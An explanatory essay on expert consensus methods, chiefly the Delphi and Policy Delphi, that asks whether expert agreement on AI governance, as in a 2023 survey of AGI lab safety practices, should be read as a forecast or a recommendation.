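# Do expert consensus exercises describe how AI governance should work or how it will?

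## What expert consensus exercises are and what they were made for

An expert consensus exercise is any organised attempt to collect and summarise expert judgement. Some organisers send one questionnaire to thousands of researchers. Others ask a panel of twenty the same questions several times, or gather signatures under a common declaration. Governments, companies and research institutes have run such exercises since the 1950s on questions that data alone could not settle, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a frequent subject.

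The results are easy to misread. Suppose a newspaper reports that 80 per cent of experts agree on compulsory outside testing of advanced AI systems by 2030. This could mean that the experts expect governments to require such testing by then, or that they think governments should but doubt that any will. A company deciding whether to hire testing staff needs a forecast, while a legislator drafting a bill has more use for advice.

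AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Examples include a ban on some uses of face recognition, a technical standard for testing medical software, a public body with powers of inspection, and a developer's own rule about when to withhold a model. Many of these arrangements are new and others exist only as proposals, so there is little past experience to extrapolate from. Brown (1968) described this kind of situation in *Delphi Process*, written at RAND, an American research organisation that did much of its work for the Air Force. Planners need expert judgement, Brown wrote, when they have to choose among several courses of action and have no theory for working out the consequences of each.

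### How a Delphi runs

RAND developed the Delphi, a survey in several rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, named three basic features: answers are anonymous, the organisers feed the results of each round into the next, and a statistic represents the group's opinion.

Brown explained the procedure with a simplified question from an earlier RAND study: how many people will be alive in the year 2000? The organisers first choose a panel, in this case specialists in sociology, demography and population growth. Because they do not choose the panel at random, its answers cannot be taken to represent the whole profession. In the first questionnaire, each panellist gives an estimate and rates his or her own competence on the question from 1 (most competent) to 4. The organisers then calculate the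 median, or middle answer, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers.

In the second round, everyone receives those figures and is invited to reconsider and give reasons. Panellists with low population estimates pointed to the spread of birth control, rising prosperity, war and disease. Those with high estimates expected medical advances, slow acceptance of contraception and better farming. In the third round, the panel reads a summary of these reasons and criticises them. In the fourth, it reads the criticisms, and each member gives a final figure. The median of these figures becomes the group's answer. In the original study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), the median was about 5.1 billion for 2000, roughly a billion too low.

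Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes a variant in which only panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range have to defend or revise them. This saves time, but it leaves all the explaining to the people who disagree. Gordon and Helmer had already answered the objection that their method was unfair to the outlier, who may be right. They argued that the panel rejects an unusual opinion only when its holder fails to justify it, but conceded that in their own study they had not pressed hard enough for the minority's reasons.

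A Delphi also needs a stopping rule. According to the bibliometric study *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, rounds continue until answers are stable, the panel reaches consensus, or a preset number of rounds is complete. If the organisers continue until the panel agrees, agreement in the final report is to be expected, so readers can infer less from it.

Answers usually converge. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the final interquartile range was typically about five eighths of the original. Some of that narrowing may have had little to do with persuasion. The median date for widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, but the organisers had reworded the question along the way and the panel's membership had changed.

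Convergence does not guarantee accuracy either. Brown reported a small RAND experiment of 1964, called "Twenty Questions", in which staff members estimated quantities that could be looked up in an almanac. One group answered four times and received feedback; a control group answered twice and received none. The organisers measured error by adding up the absolute value of log(x/T) over all the questions, where x is the group's median and T the true value, so an estimate of half the truth counted as badly as one of double. The control group converged simply by thinking again, and the feedback group reached a sharper consensus. But at the second round, the feedback group's estimates were no more accurate than the control group's.

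When the question asks for a rating instead of a number, the published result is usually a share, such as the percentage of panellists who agree. Organisers call that share a consensus if it reaches a consensus threshold, the level of agreement they require. There is no standard threshold. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 studies and found that some researchers use 51 per cent, others recommend 75 to 80 per cent, and others require an average of 3 on a four-point scale or use the interquartile range.

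These differences can decide whether a proposal is reported as having consensus. Suppose ten panellists rate a proposal 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, where 3 and 4 mean agreement. Seven in ten agree, so the proposal passes if the threshold is 51 per cent and fails if it is 75. If the test is an average rating of at least 3, the proposal passes using the median, 3, but not the mean, 2.9. Several methodologists advise setting the threshold while designing the study. Vicente Oliva notes that in practice it is often more convenient to set it after tabulating the first round, when the organisers can see which level will yield a consensus.

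### Surveys, signed statements and forecasting panels

In an ordinary one-round survey, each respondent answers without seeing what the others think, so the spread of answers shows their separate opinions. The final spread in a Delphi shows how much disagreement remains after panelists have seen and considered the group's answers. Surveys can reach far more people, and with good sampling they can describe a whole profession.

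For a signed statement, the organisers write a text and invite people to sign it. Nobody revises an answer, and there is no median to report. The number of signatures shows how many people accepted the wording, but not how many declined or what they would have preferred.

Members of a forecasting panel give probabilities for events, such as a given parliament passing a given law by a set date. The organisers fix a resolution criterion in advance, which is the rule that settles whether the event has happened, and they can later score every forecaster against it. Some panels include superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. Panel members may well see one another's estimates and reasons, much as in a Delphi, but a Delphi usually has no scoring.

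### RAND and the forecasting Delphi

The method began in the early 1950s with Project Delphi, an Air Force-sponsored RAND study on the use of expert opinion. About a decade later, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the study and gave the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

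In the first Delphi, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner, choosing which American industries to attack and estimating how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a stated amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. The largest estimate of the number of bombs was at first about a hundred times the smallest, but only about three times by the last round. The experts' lists of targets had only the steel industry in common. Seven people are too few to prove much, but their opinions converged on a question of quantity and largely not on a question about what to do.

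Gordon and Helmer took the method outside defence planning. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 35 of those worked at RAND. For most events, they asked panellists for a date and reported the year by which the median panellist gave the event an even chance of having happened. In an early round, for example, the median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with an interquartile range from 1972 to 1988.

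Even this forecasting study included questions that weren't forecasts. Its automation panel proposed ten remedies for unemployment caused by machines and rated each for its effectiveness, its desirability and the probability that anyone would carry it out. The three ratings mostly rose and fell together. Creating new types of employment ranked near the top on all three, and laws protecting household and service jobs from automation ranked at the bottom. Shortening the working week by a fifth fitted the pattern less well, because the panel was lukewarm about it but still thought it fairly likely.

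Gordon and Helmer recognised that a panellist who believes a published forecast will affect events may adjust their answer to influence them, and so become "a would-be manipulator of the future". They thought this temptation was real but denied that it made honest forecasting logically impossible.

Other organisers soon used the format only to make choices. In 1966 a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a panel nearly a hundred proposed educational reforms and asked its members to divide an imaginary budget of ten billion dollars among the reforms. Brown reported that the participants knew the field and were used to making decisions but still found the choices hard.

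### Turoff's Policy Delphi

Murray Turoff, a physicist by training who worked on emergency planning in the executive office of the US president, named this second use the Policy Delphi and gave it its own design. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the options and disagreements on a policy question and need not produce one agreed answer. Turoff introduced it in 1969 and described it in print in 1970. A fuller account followed in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), the handbook he edited with Harold Linstone.

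Turoff assumed that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate a particular effect of a measure, but if analysis could settle the issue to everyone's satisfaction, it would no longer be a policy issue. He also assumed that decision-makers want a panel to show them every option, with the evidence for and against each, rather than decide for them. Consensus is therefore secondary, and a sponsor may even ask for a design that makes it unlikely.

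He meant the method to help committees, which in his view had grown too large and too cautious to argue properly. Ten to fifty people would take part before a smaller committee met. The organisers state the issue, collect the options, and find out where the panel already agrees. They then ask for the reasons behind any disagreements and have the panel weigh those reasons and reconsider the options. The full process takes about five rounds, though organisers usually save one or two by supplying an initial list of options themselves.

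Because the material consists of arguments, the panel needs scales for judging them. Turoff thought it needed at least four, each with four grades, and he defined every grade so that two people who ticked "important" would mean roughly the same thing.

| Scale | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Very desirable: benefits with little or no harm, justifiable on its own merits | Very undesirable: major harm, not justifiable |
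| Feasibility | Definitely feasible: no research needed, no political roadblocks, acceptable to the public | Definitely unfeasible: unworkable |
| Importance | Very important: a first-order priority | Unimportant: no relevance, drop the item |
| Confidence | Certain: low risk of being wrong | Unreliable: great risk of being wrong, no use for a decision |

Panellists rate the options for desirability and feasibility, and the supporting arguments for importance and confidence. They may decline to judge an item, but there is no neutral grade because Turoff wanted to push people to take a position. He valued items that the panel found desirable but unfeasible, or feasible but undesirable, because they start the most discussion.

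None of the four scales rates how likely a policy is to be adopted. Feasibility comes closest because it covers political obstacles, but a panellist can, without contradiction, call a testing law definitely feasible and expect parliament never to pass it. Confidence refers to the soundness of an argument, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. Turoff left likelihood to an optional later step, in which the organisers take the desirable options and ask how probable each would be if certain actions were taken.

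Turoff also cared about how these exercises summarise the votes. He took a measure of polarisation from the planner Jerry Schneider, which splits the panel into subgroups, finds each subgroup's average vote, and adds up the differences between every pair of averages. If three subgroups average 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, and the item scores 4. If all three average 2.5, it scores 0. When the subgroups are the same size, the overall average is 2.5 in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would hide the disagreement. Turoff was content for a panel to begin in agreement and end in disagreement, if its members had learned that the issue was more complex than they had thought.

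By the mid-1970s, Delphi was established as a method for both forecasting and policy questions. Linstone and Turoff wrote that most Delphis were still pure forecasting, and their book includes panels on the future of plastics and steel. It also includes a national Delphi on drug-abuse policy, whose questionnaire contained statements about what "should" or "should not" happen. The procedure was much the same for both. A small team wrote the questions, summarised the anonymous answers and sent the summaries back to the panel for another round. Vicente Oliva calls studies of possible change "exploratory" and studies of how to reach a desirable future "normative", and finds that the Policy Delphi can be used for either.

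A criticism of one use of Delphi may matter less for the other. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi by the standards of social experiments and sampling and found it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique", though he allowed that it might have some value as an informal way of generating ideas. This is a serious criticism of a panel whose median is supposed to predict something. It matters much less for a Policy Delphi whose sponsor wants a list of options and objections, unless somebody quotes the panel's percentages as a measurement of expert opinion.

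Both purposes persist in research on AI, sometimes in a single paragraph. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey on the impact of machine learning on family medicine, describes the method as a way to establish "consensus predictions" and, a few lines later, as a good fit for setting goals and assessing needs in policy-making. The procedure it describes, in which panelists answer anonymously, see the group's trends and then reconsider their answers, would fit either task, so readers have to check the wording of the questions to learn which one the panel performed.

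## Predictions, recommendations and statements that contain both

The kind of claim a panel has agreed on often depends on a single verb. For example, a regular proposal in AI governance is a law requiring companies to get a licence before they train very large AI models. A panellist can make at least four different claims about it.

| Type of claim | What the speaker asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
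| Prediction | Something will happen, and events can show the claim to be right or wrong | Parliament will require a licence for training large AI models by the end of 2030. |
| Recommendation | Someone should do something | Parliament should require a licence for training large AI models by the end of 2030. |
| Feasibility judgement | Someone is able to do something, given the technical, legal and political obstacles | Parliament could require a licence for training large AI models by the end of 2030. |
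| Conditional forecast | Something will happen if a stated condition holds | If a serious AI accident happens first, Parliament will require a licence for training large AI models by the end of 2030. |

If Parliament has not passed the law by the end of 2030, the prediction was wrong, but the recommendation may still have been sound, because parliaments sometimes ignore good advice. Passing the law would prove the feasibility judgement right, but failing to pass it would not prove the judgement wrong, since Parliament may have been able to act and chosen not to. Nobody can score the conditional forecast unless there is an accident.

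"If Parliament requires a licence, the chance of a disaster will halve" is a conditional forecast of the law's effects, not a forecast of whether it will pass. Recommendations depend on such forecasts. Two experts can agree about the effects of licensing and still disagree about whether any parliament will vote for it.

Some questionnaires combine several claims in one statement. In Linstone and Turoff's handbook, Turoff advised organisers to split compound statements before putting them to a vote, except those of the form "if A then B". If a statement reads "regulators should, and by 2030 will, require outside audits", a panellist who accepts the "should" but not the "will" cannot answer accurately.

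### What goes into a recommendation

A recommendation combines several opinions. Let p0 be the chance of an AI disaster without the licence, p1 the chance with it, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the licensing scheme in the same units as L. The licence lowers the chance of the loss by p0 − p1, so on average it saves (p0 − p1) × L. An expert who reasons this way favours the licence if

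(p0 − p1) × L > C

Here p0 and p1 are conditional forecasts of what would happen if Parliament did nothing and if it acted, respectively. L and C depend partly on factual estimates, such as how many people a disaster would hurt and what companies would pay to comply, and partly on values, such as how much delay to useful research the expert would accept to avoid a given harm. The rule is a simplification that, for example, ignores alternatives to a licence and treats a tiny chance of a huge loss like a large chance of a small one.

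Now take two experts who both set L at 100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without the licence (p0) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster with the licence (p1) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected saving, (p0 − p1) × L | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cost (C) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Favours the licence? | Yes | Yes |

The organisers of a survey would report unanimous support. Yet A thinks a disaster is ten times as likely as B does, and the two agree only because B also expects licensing to cost a tenth as much. If a trial scheme showed that the true cost was 1, rather than A's estimate of 2 or B's of 0.2, A would still support the licence and B would not. People can therefore agree about what should happen while disagreeing widely about the facts, and new evidence can end their agreement.

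The formula also leaves out the adoption probability, the chance that Parliament will pass the law. A could put that chance at 5 per cent or 90 per cent and the result would be the same. The adoption probability matters when deciding whether to campaign for the law. The law is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to A and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to B. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points would be worth 0.3 to A and 0.03 to B, so A might join it and B might not, although both gave the same answer. In practice, some panellists probably rate a measure lower because they are pessimistic about politicians, but a reader cannot infer that pessimism from the rating.

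Experts state some parts of this reasoning more often than others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. Speakers stated 95 per cent of their forecasts openly but left 42.5 per cent of their evaluations for the models to infer. On whether AI threatens human survival, causal claims and forecasts accounted for about two thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists, and evaluations for 11 per cent. In terms of the formula, the two sides mostly disputed p0 and p1. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and inferring unstated values is difficult. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, the values behind a recommendation are the part of the reasoning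 least likely to be stated.

The same study includes a case in which people share a forecast but disagree about what to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thought the transition would lead to a richer society and was no cause for concern, while Dalio thought it was an emergency that needed a serious plan. Koçak and colleagues traced the disagreement to two causal questions, including whether the gains would spread without government action, and two value questions, including whether a change that is good on average justifies intervention.

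### Agreement for opposite reasons

A and B at least agree that the licence would make a disaster less likely. People can also back the same measure because they disagree about both what it will do and what they want. Mongin (2015) called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact while adding a little convenience. Mongin argued that an outside funder should give their unanimous vote no weight, because their reasons conflict.

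An AI licence could attract the same kind of support. One expert might favour it because she expects and wants it to slow the industry down, while another favours it because he expects and wants it to reassure customers and speed the industry up. At most one of them is right about the effect, so at least one will regret the advice. Mongin showed that, in the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order will agree spuriously in this way about infinitely many pairs of options.

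Averaging people's beliefs and values can overturn a preference they all share. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a duel in which each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. Each believes he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight. Averaging their beliefs and values gives each man a 50 per cent chance of winning and gives either man's death a score of (1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −2, which is much worse than the 0 for calling the duel off. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed that the same thing can happen with a panel of experts, and he thought the averages were the better guide. Even people who share the same range of probabilities can reach what *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025)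 calls a "merely superficial consensus", because each can rely on a different probability within the range.

A legislator who must act before anyone can settle the forecasts may still be glad that A and B both say yes. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that people concerned with AI's near-term harms and those concerned with its long-term risks seek "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from legal scholarship for agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI conference organise such agreement, points to the view that regulators should judge openly released models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Experts who accept that test still disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

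Asterisk's 2025 essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a fuller case, written by two groups with opposed expectations. Three people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both groups agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems, and that governments should build technical expertise. They thought these steps sensible in any future they could imagine, so their agreement is more robust than the support for Mongin's bridge. It is evidence in favour of audits, but not of when powerful AI will arrive or whether governments will require audits.

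### From "should" to "will"

Readers who treat a recommendation as a forecast are relying on an argument that they rarely write down. In full, it goes something like this:

1. The panel agreed that measure X should be adopted.
2. The panel's opinion matches that of experts in general.
3. The people with the power to adopt X know what experts think and give it enough weight to act on it.
4. Those people have the legal authority, votes, money and time to adopt X, and no stronger pressure stops them.
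5. So X will probably be adopted.

A study's results show whether a panel agreed on a recommendation, provided that the reader checks the wording and the consensus threshold. Whether the panel is typical of experts depends on how the organisers chose it. Treating the recommendation as a prediction also assumes that experts influence the people who decide. This assumption most needs support, but consensus studies seldom provide any, and without that support readers learn only what experts want.

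Influence also has to be strong. Suppose legislatures adopt 10% of the measures that experts ignore and 20% of the measures that experts endorse. Expert support would then double a measure's chances, but an endorsed measure would still probably fail.

Some evidence favours the influence premise. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the experts' warning. This shows that experts can influence what a leader proposes, but not that they influence what states adopt.

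But Turoff argued that on a policy question an expert becomes one more advocate, who must compete with the advocates of interest groups. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) cite the economist George Stigler in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. His theory is that regulation often serves the firms it covers, because a few large companies have more reason to lobby than millions of consumers do. On that theory, expert opinion matters most when it suits the industry.

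The premise is easier to defend when the panellists make the decisions, as company executives do about company practices. Even then, they may not act on their own opinions. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Publishing a recommendation can help to bring about its adoption, but it does so by influencing those who decide, so the argument still rests on the same premise.

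### Words that are hard to place

"Will", "should", "could" and "if" make the type of claim plain. Many statements about AI governance avoid all four.

If experts agree that yearly outside audits are best practice, they may mean that the most careful companies already carry them out, which an investigator could check today, or that every company ought to. One way to tell is to ask whether audits would still be best practice if no company did them. Neither meaning is a forecast that other companies will adopt audits. Experts may not even agree on what best practice is, since Carvão and colleagues find little worldwide consensus about best practices in AI legislation.

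The 2023 statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". "Should" makes this a recommendation, but the sentence contains no probability, cost or measure, so people with very different estimates could sign it. In the formula, an expert who sets L at 10,000 and C at 2 needs a fall of only 0.02 percentage points in the chance of disaster. Probability estimates published elsewhere concern different questions. The proposal for an international agreement quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent chance that things turn out catastrophically. It also cites a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI that can outperform people at every task. By contrast, "AI safety is a priority for this government" describes the present, and budgets could show it to be false.

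A claim that something is **inevitable** gives it a probability of 100 per cent but usually no date, so no event can refute the claim. Fisher and Severini argue that confidence about transformative AI rests on beliefs about how technology develops through history, as well as on technical knowledge. They contrast the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was surer that a technological "singularity" would come than of how, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made a conditional forecast that such a transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. People often use the word "inevitable" to give advice too. Fisher and Severini note that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Similarly, a person who calls AI regulation inevitable may be urging companies to prepare for it.

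**Governments cannot keep pace.** Taken literally, this is a judgement about what is feasible, and one government that kept pace would refute it. Carvão and colleagues report that legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem", a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Many speakers probably mean the weaker prediction that governments will not keep up. People who agree on that prediction can still make opposite recommendations. Some might want light rules that regulators can revise quickly, while others might want developers to slow down until the law catches up. Testing the prediction would require naming the governments, the rules and how much delay counts as falling behind.

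"By 2030 most large economies will have robust AI governance" is worded as a prediction, but answering it also requires a judgement about what counts as robust. One panellist may accept a voluntary code, while another demands a funded regulator with the power to halt training. If they answer 70 and 20 per cent, they may expect exactly the same laws and disagree only about the standard.

### Whether facts and values come apart

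Philosophers have argued for decades about words like "robust". The argument starts from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up the claim as "nobody can deduce an 'ought' from an 'is'". Philosophers still dispute how to read the passage, but the usual interpretation fits the licence formula, because no values of p0 and p1 yield a recommendation until someone adds L and C. The Asterisk essay handles the step well by announcing a turn to policy after five points that are mostly forecasts.

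The argument that governance measures will be adopted because experts agree on them infers a forecast from a fact about expert opinion. It therefore does not cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and its strength depends on evidence about how much experts influence adoption.

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concepts" for ideas that both describe and evaluate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Good" and "ought", by contrast, evaluate with little or no description. Thick concepts make it hard to sort claims into facts and values. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a description can entail an evaluation, because it is inconsistent to accept that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude.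 Someone might similarly argue that describing a regulator as having no staff or powers entails that it is weak.

R. M. Hare, who held that moral language mainly prescribes, replied that by the same reasoning, anyone who accepted that a man was born in Germany would have to accept an ethnic slur for Germans and the contempt that goes with it. Hare thought that a speaker who rejects the contempt can state the same facts with a neutral word. On his view, a panel could always replace "robust" with a plain description. But as Foot had pointed out, refusing to use a word does not make it false. Dried plums are still prunes, for example, even if the person eating them hates the word "prune".

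John McDowell doubted that a value-laden word can always be replaced with a neutral description. He argued that someone wholly outside the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to, so no value-free description can match it. The same may be true of "robust". Organisers could define robust governance as binding rules, a funded regulator and heavy fines, and then find a country that has all three but whose largest company controls the regulator. Most experts would refuse to call that robust, because they meant governance good enough to prevent serious harm.

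McDowell's argument is a good reason not to expect perfect translations, but predictions still differ from recommendations. "Parliament will pass a cruel law" is a prediction, even though "cruel" is an evaluative word. A reader can sort claims by whether the speaker is asserting that something will happen or that someone should do it, without settling whether evaluations are a kind of fact. Similarly, a forecasting question can do without a perfect synonym for "robust" if it has a resolution criterion that every panellist understands in the same way, such as a regulator with the legal power to fine developers and a yearly budget above a stated sum. That criterion could be met in a country whose governance is poor, so nobody should report the result as a forecast of robust governance.

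A broader objection is that value judgements shape an analysis well before anyone chooses its wording. Carvão and colleagues argue that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible because every framework involves choices about what to measure and how to weigh it. They recommend documenting those choices so that others can contest them. Forecasting panels face the same problem, because organisers who ask about disasters but not about medical advances that a licence might delay have already judged what matters. Once the organisers have fixed the criterion, though, they can score supporters and opponents of licensing by the same rule.

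## Surveys and statements on what AI developers should do, and what followed

In the spring of 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, asked experts what the companies building the most advanced AI should do to make it safe. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that respondents on average agreed with all fifty measures on the list. More than three years later, enough has happened to check how accurate that agreement would have been as a forecast.

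### The 2023 survey

The survey was about "AGI labs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues counted five companies as AGI labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they want to build AGI, and Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. They invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Everyone answered once, so this was not a Delphi. But 21 of those invited attended an online workshop on the subject on 5 May, and some may have compared views before answering.

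Almost every statement took the form "AGI labs should...". Respondents chose from "strongly disagree" (−2), "somewhat disagree" (−1), "neither agree nor disagree" (0), "somewhat agree" (1) and "strongly agree" (2), or ticked "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all fifty in that time.

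The average score was 1.39. On the average statement, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Seven statements reached 98 per cent agreement, meaning everyone but one person, and the five of these with the highest average scores became the paper's headline result. They were that labs should:

- assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it;
- test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people;
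- commission outside audits of a powerful model before release;
- restrict who can use a released model, and how;
- commission outside "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The least popular idea was that labs should notify one another before releasing powerful models. It scored 0.4, and about 42 per cent of respondents agreed.

Lab employees supported the list as a whole more strongly than academics or people from think tanks and nonprofit organisations, whom Schuett and colleagues grouped as civil society. The groups were small (25 from labs and 13 from each of the others), and only this overall difference was statistically significant, but some of the differences on single statements are suggestive.

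| Average score | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Notify the appropriate state body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Lab employees were also cooler about pausing development when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else).

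Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. They regarded the abstract wording as "a feature, not a bug", because broad support would show which practices were worth working out in detail. They also pointed out that they had not specified when labs should start, so some respondents might have read a statement as meaning now and others as meaning when AGI is close.

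The surveys also did not ask for reasons, so their results don't show, for example, whether people gave a low score to notifying other labs because they thought it was a bad idea or because they thought it would never work. Turoff's scales, described earlier, would separate these into answers about desirability and feasibility.

### Two reviews of the survey

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

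The first evaluator worried that the sample might over-represent people who already favoured strict safety rules, and noted that more than 40 per cent of respondents worked at AGI labs. The share of lab employees probably had little effect on the headline average, since giving the three groups equal weight would lower it only from 1.39 to about 1.35. Schuett and colleagues' choice of academics and think tanks is a more serious problem. They acknowledged that their list leaned strongly towards specialists in AGI safety and was probably biased towards people they knew. Equally expert aviation safety engineers or competition lawyers, for example, might have answered differently.

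The same evaluator objected that the statements capture agreement in principle without making respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance, such as whether they would still support audits or red teaming that significantly delayed a product's release. In terms of the licence formula, respondents gave a verdict without being told C, the cost. A respondent who imagined a two-week audit and one who imagined a six-month audit could both have ticked "strongly agree".

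The second evaluator questioned where the statements came from. Schuett and colleagues had taken some of them from practices that labs already followed or had announced, so lab employees could be expected to endorse them. Schuett and colleagues had read the higher lab scores as a sign that people closer to the technology support safety practices more. The evaluator's explanation seems at least as good, and it fits lab employees' lack of enthusiasm for notifying the state. It fits less well with their strong support for letting rivals examine their models, which was hardly an established practice. The evaluator recommended stating a rule for which statements to include.

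According to one of the reviews, the paper also drew a conclusion that went beyond the data. The paper says its findings suggest that labs need to improve their risk management, but experts' agreement that labs should have a chief risk officer doesn't show how well labs manage risk without one. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluations with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, called for a new survey that would take sampling and question design more seriously.

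### What happened to the five practices

The survey's respondents recommended practices but did not forecast whether they would be adopted. If a reader in 2023 had treated each 98 per cent figure as the chance that the practice would be in place by the end of 2026, they should have expected 4.9 of the five to be in place, and even one failure would have been a surprise. The survey offers no criterion for scoring such a forecast. "In place" could mean that a company follows the practice, has promised to follow it, or is legally required to follow it.

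AI companies were already using many of the listed practices when the survey went out. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2023 that labs were conducting extensive risk assessments before release, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working on dangerous capability evaluations, and that red teaming was common at all three. OpenAI listed customer screening, one way to restrict use, among its safety practices. Outside audits were the exception. OpenAI had announced plans to commission them, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

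The companies have since made more formal promises. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out how developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the chapter on safety and security. It does not list Meta. Signing is good evidence that a company has made a commitment, but weaker evidence of what it does each time it releases a model.

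The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce their large-scale risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice or show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and to test its capabilities with state-of-the-art methods.

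Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A developer may do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The code is looser on usage restrictions. Signatories must adopt appropriate safety measures, and examples include limiting access to vetted users, filtering a model's outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. The code lists red teaming as one possible method of evaluation.

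Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarised a complaint by civil society groups that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

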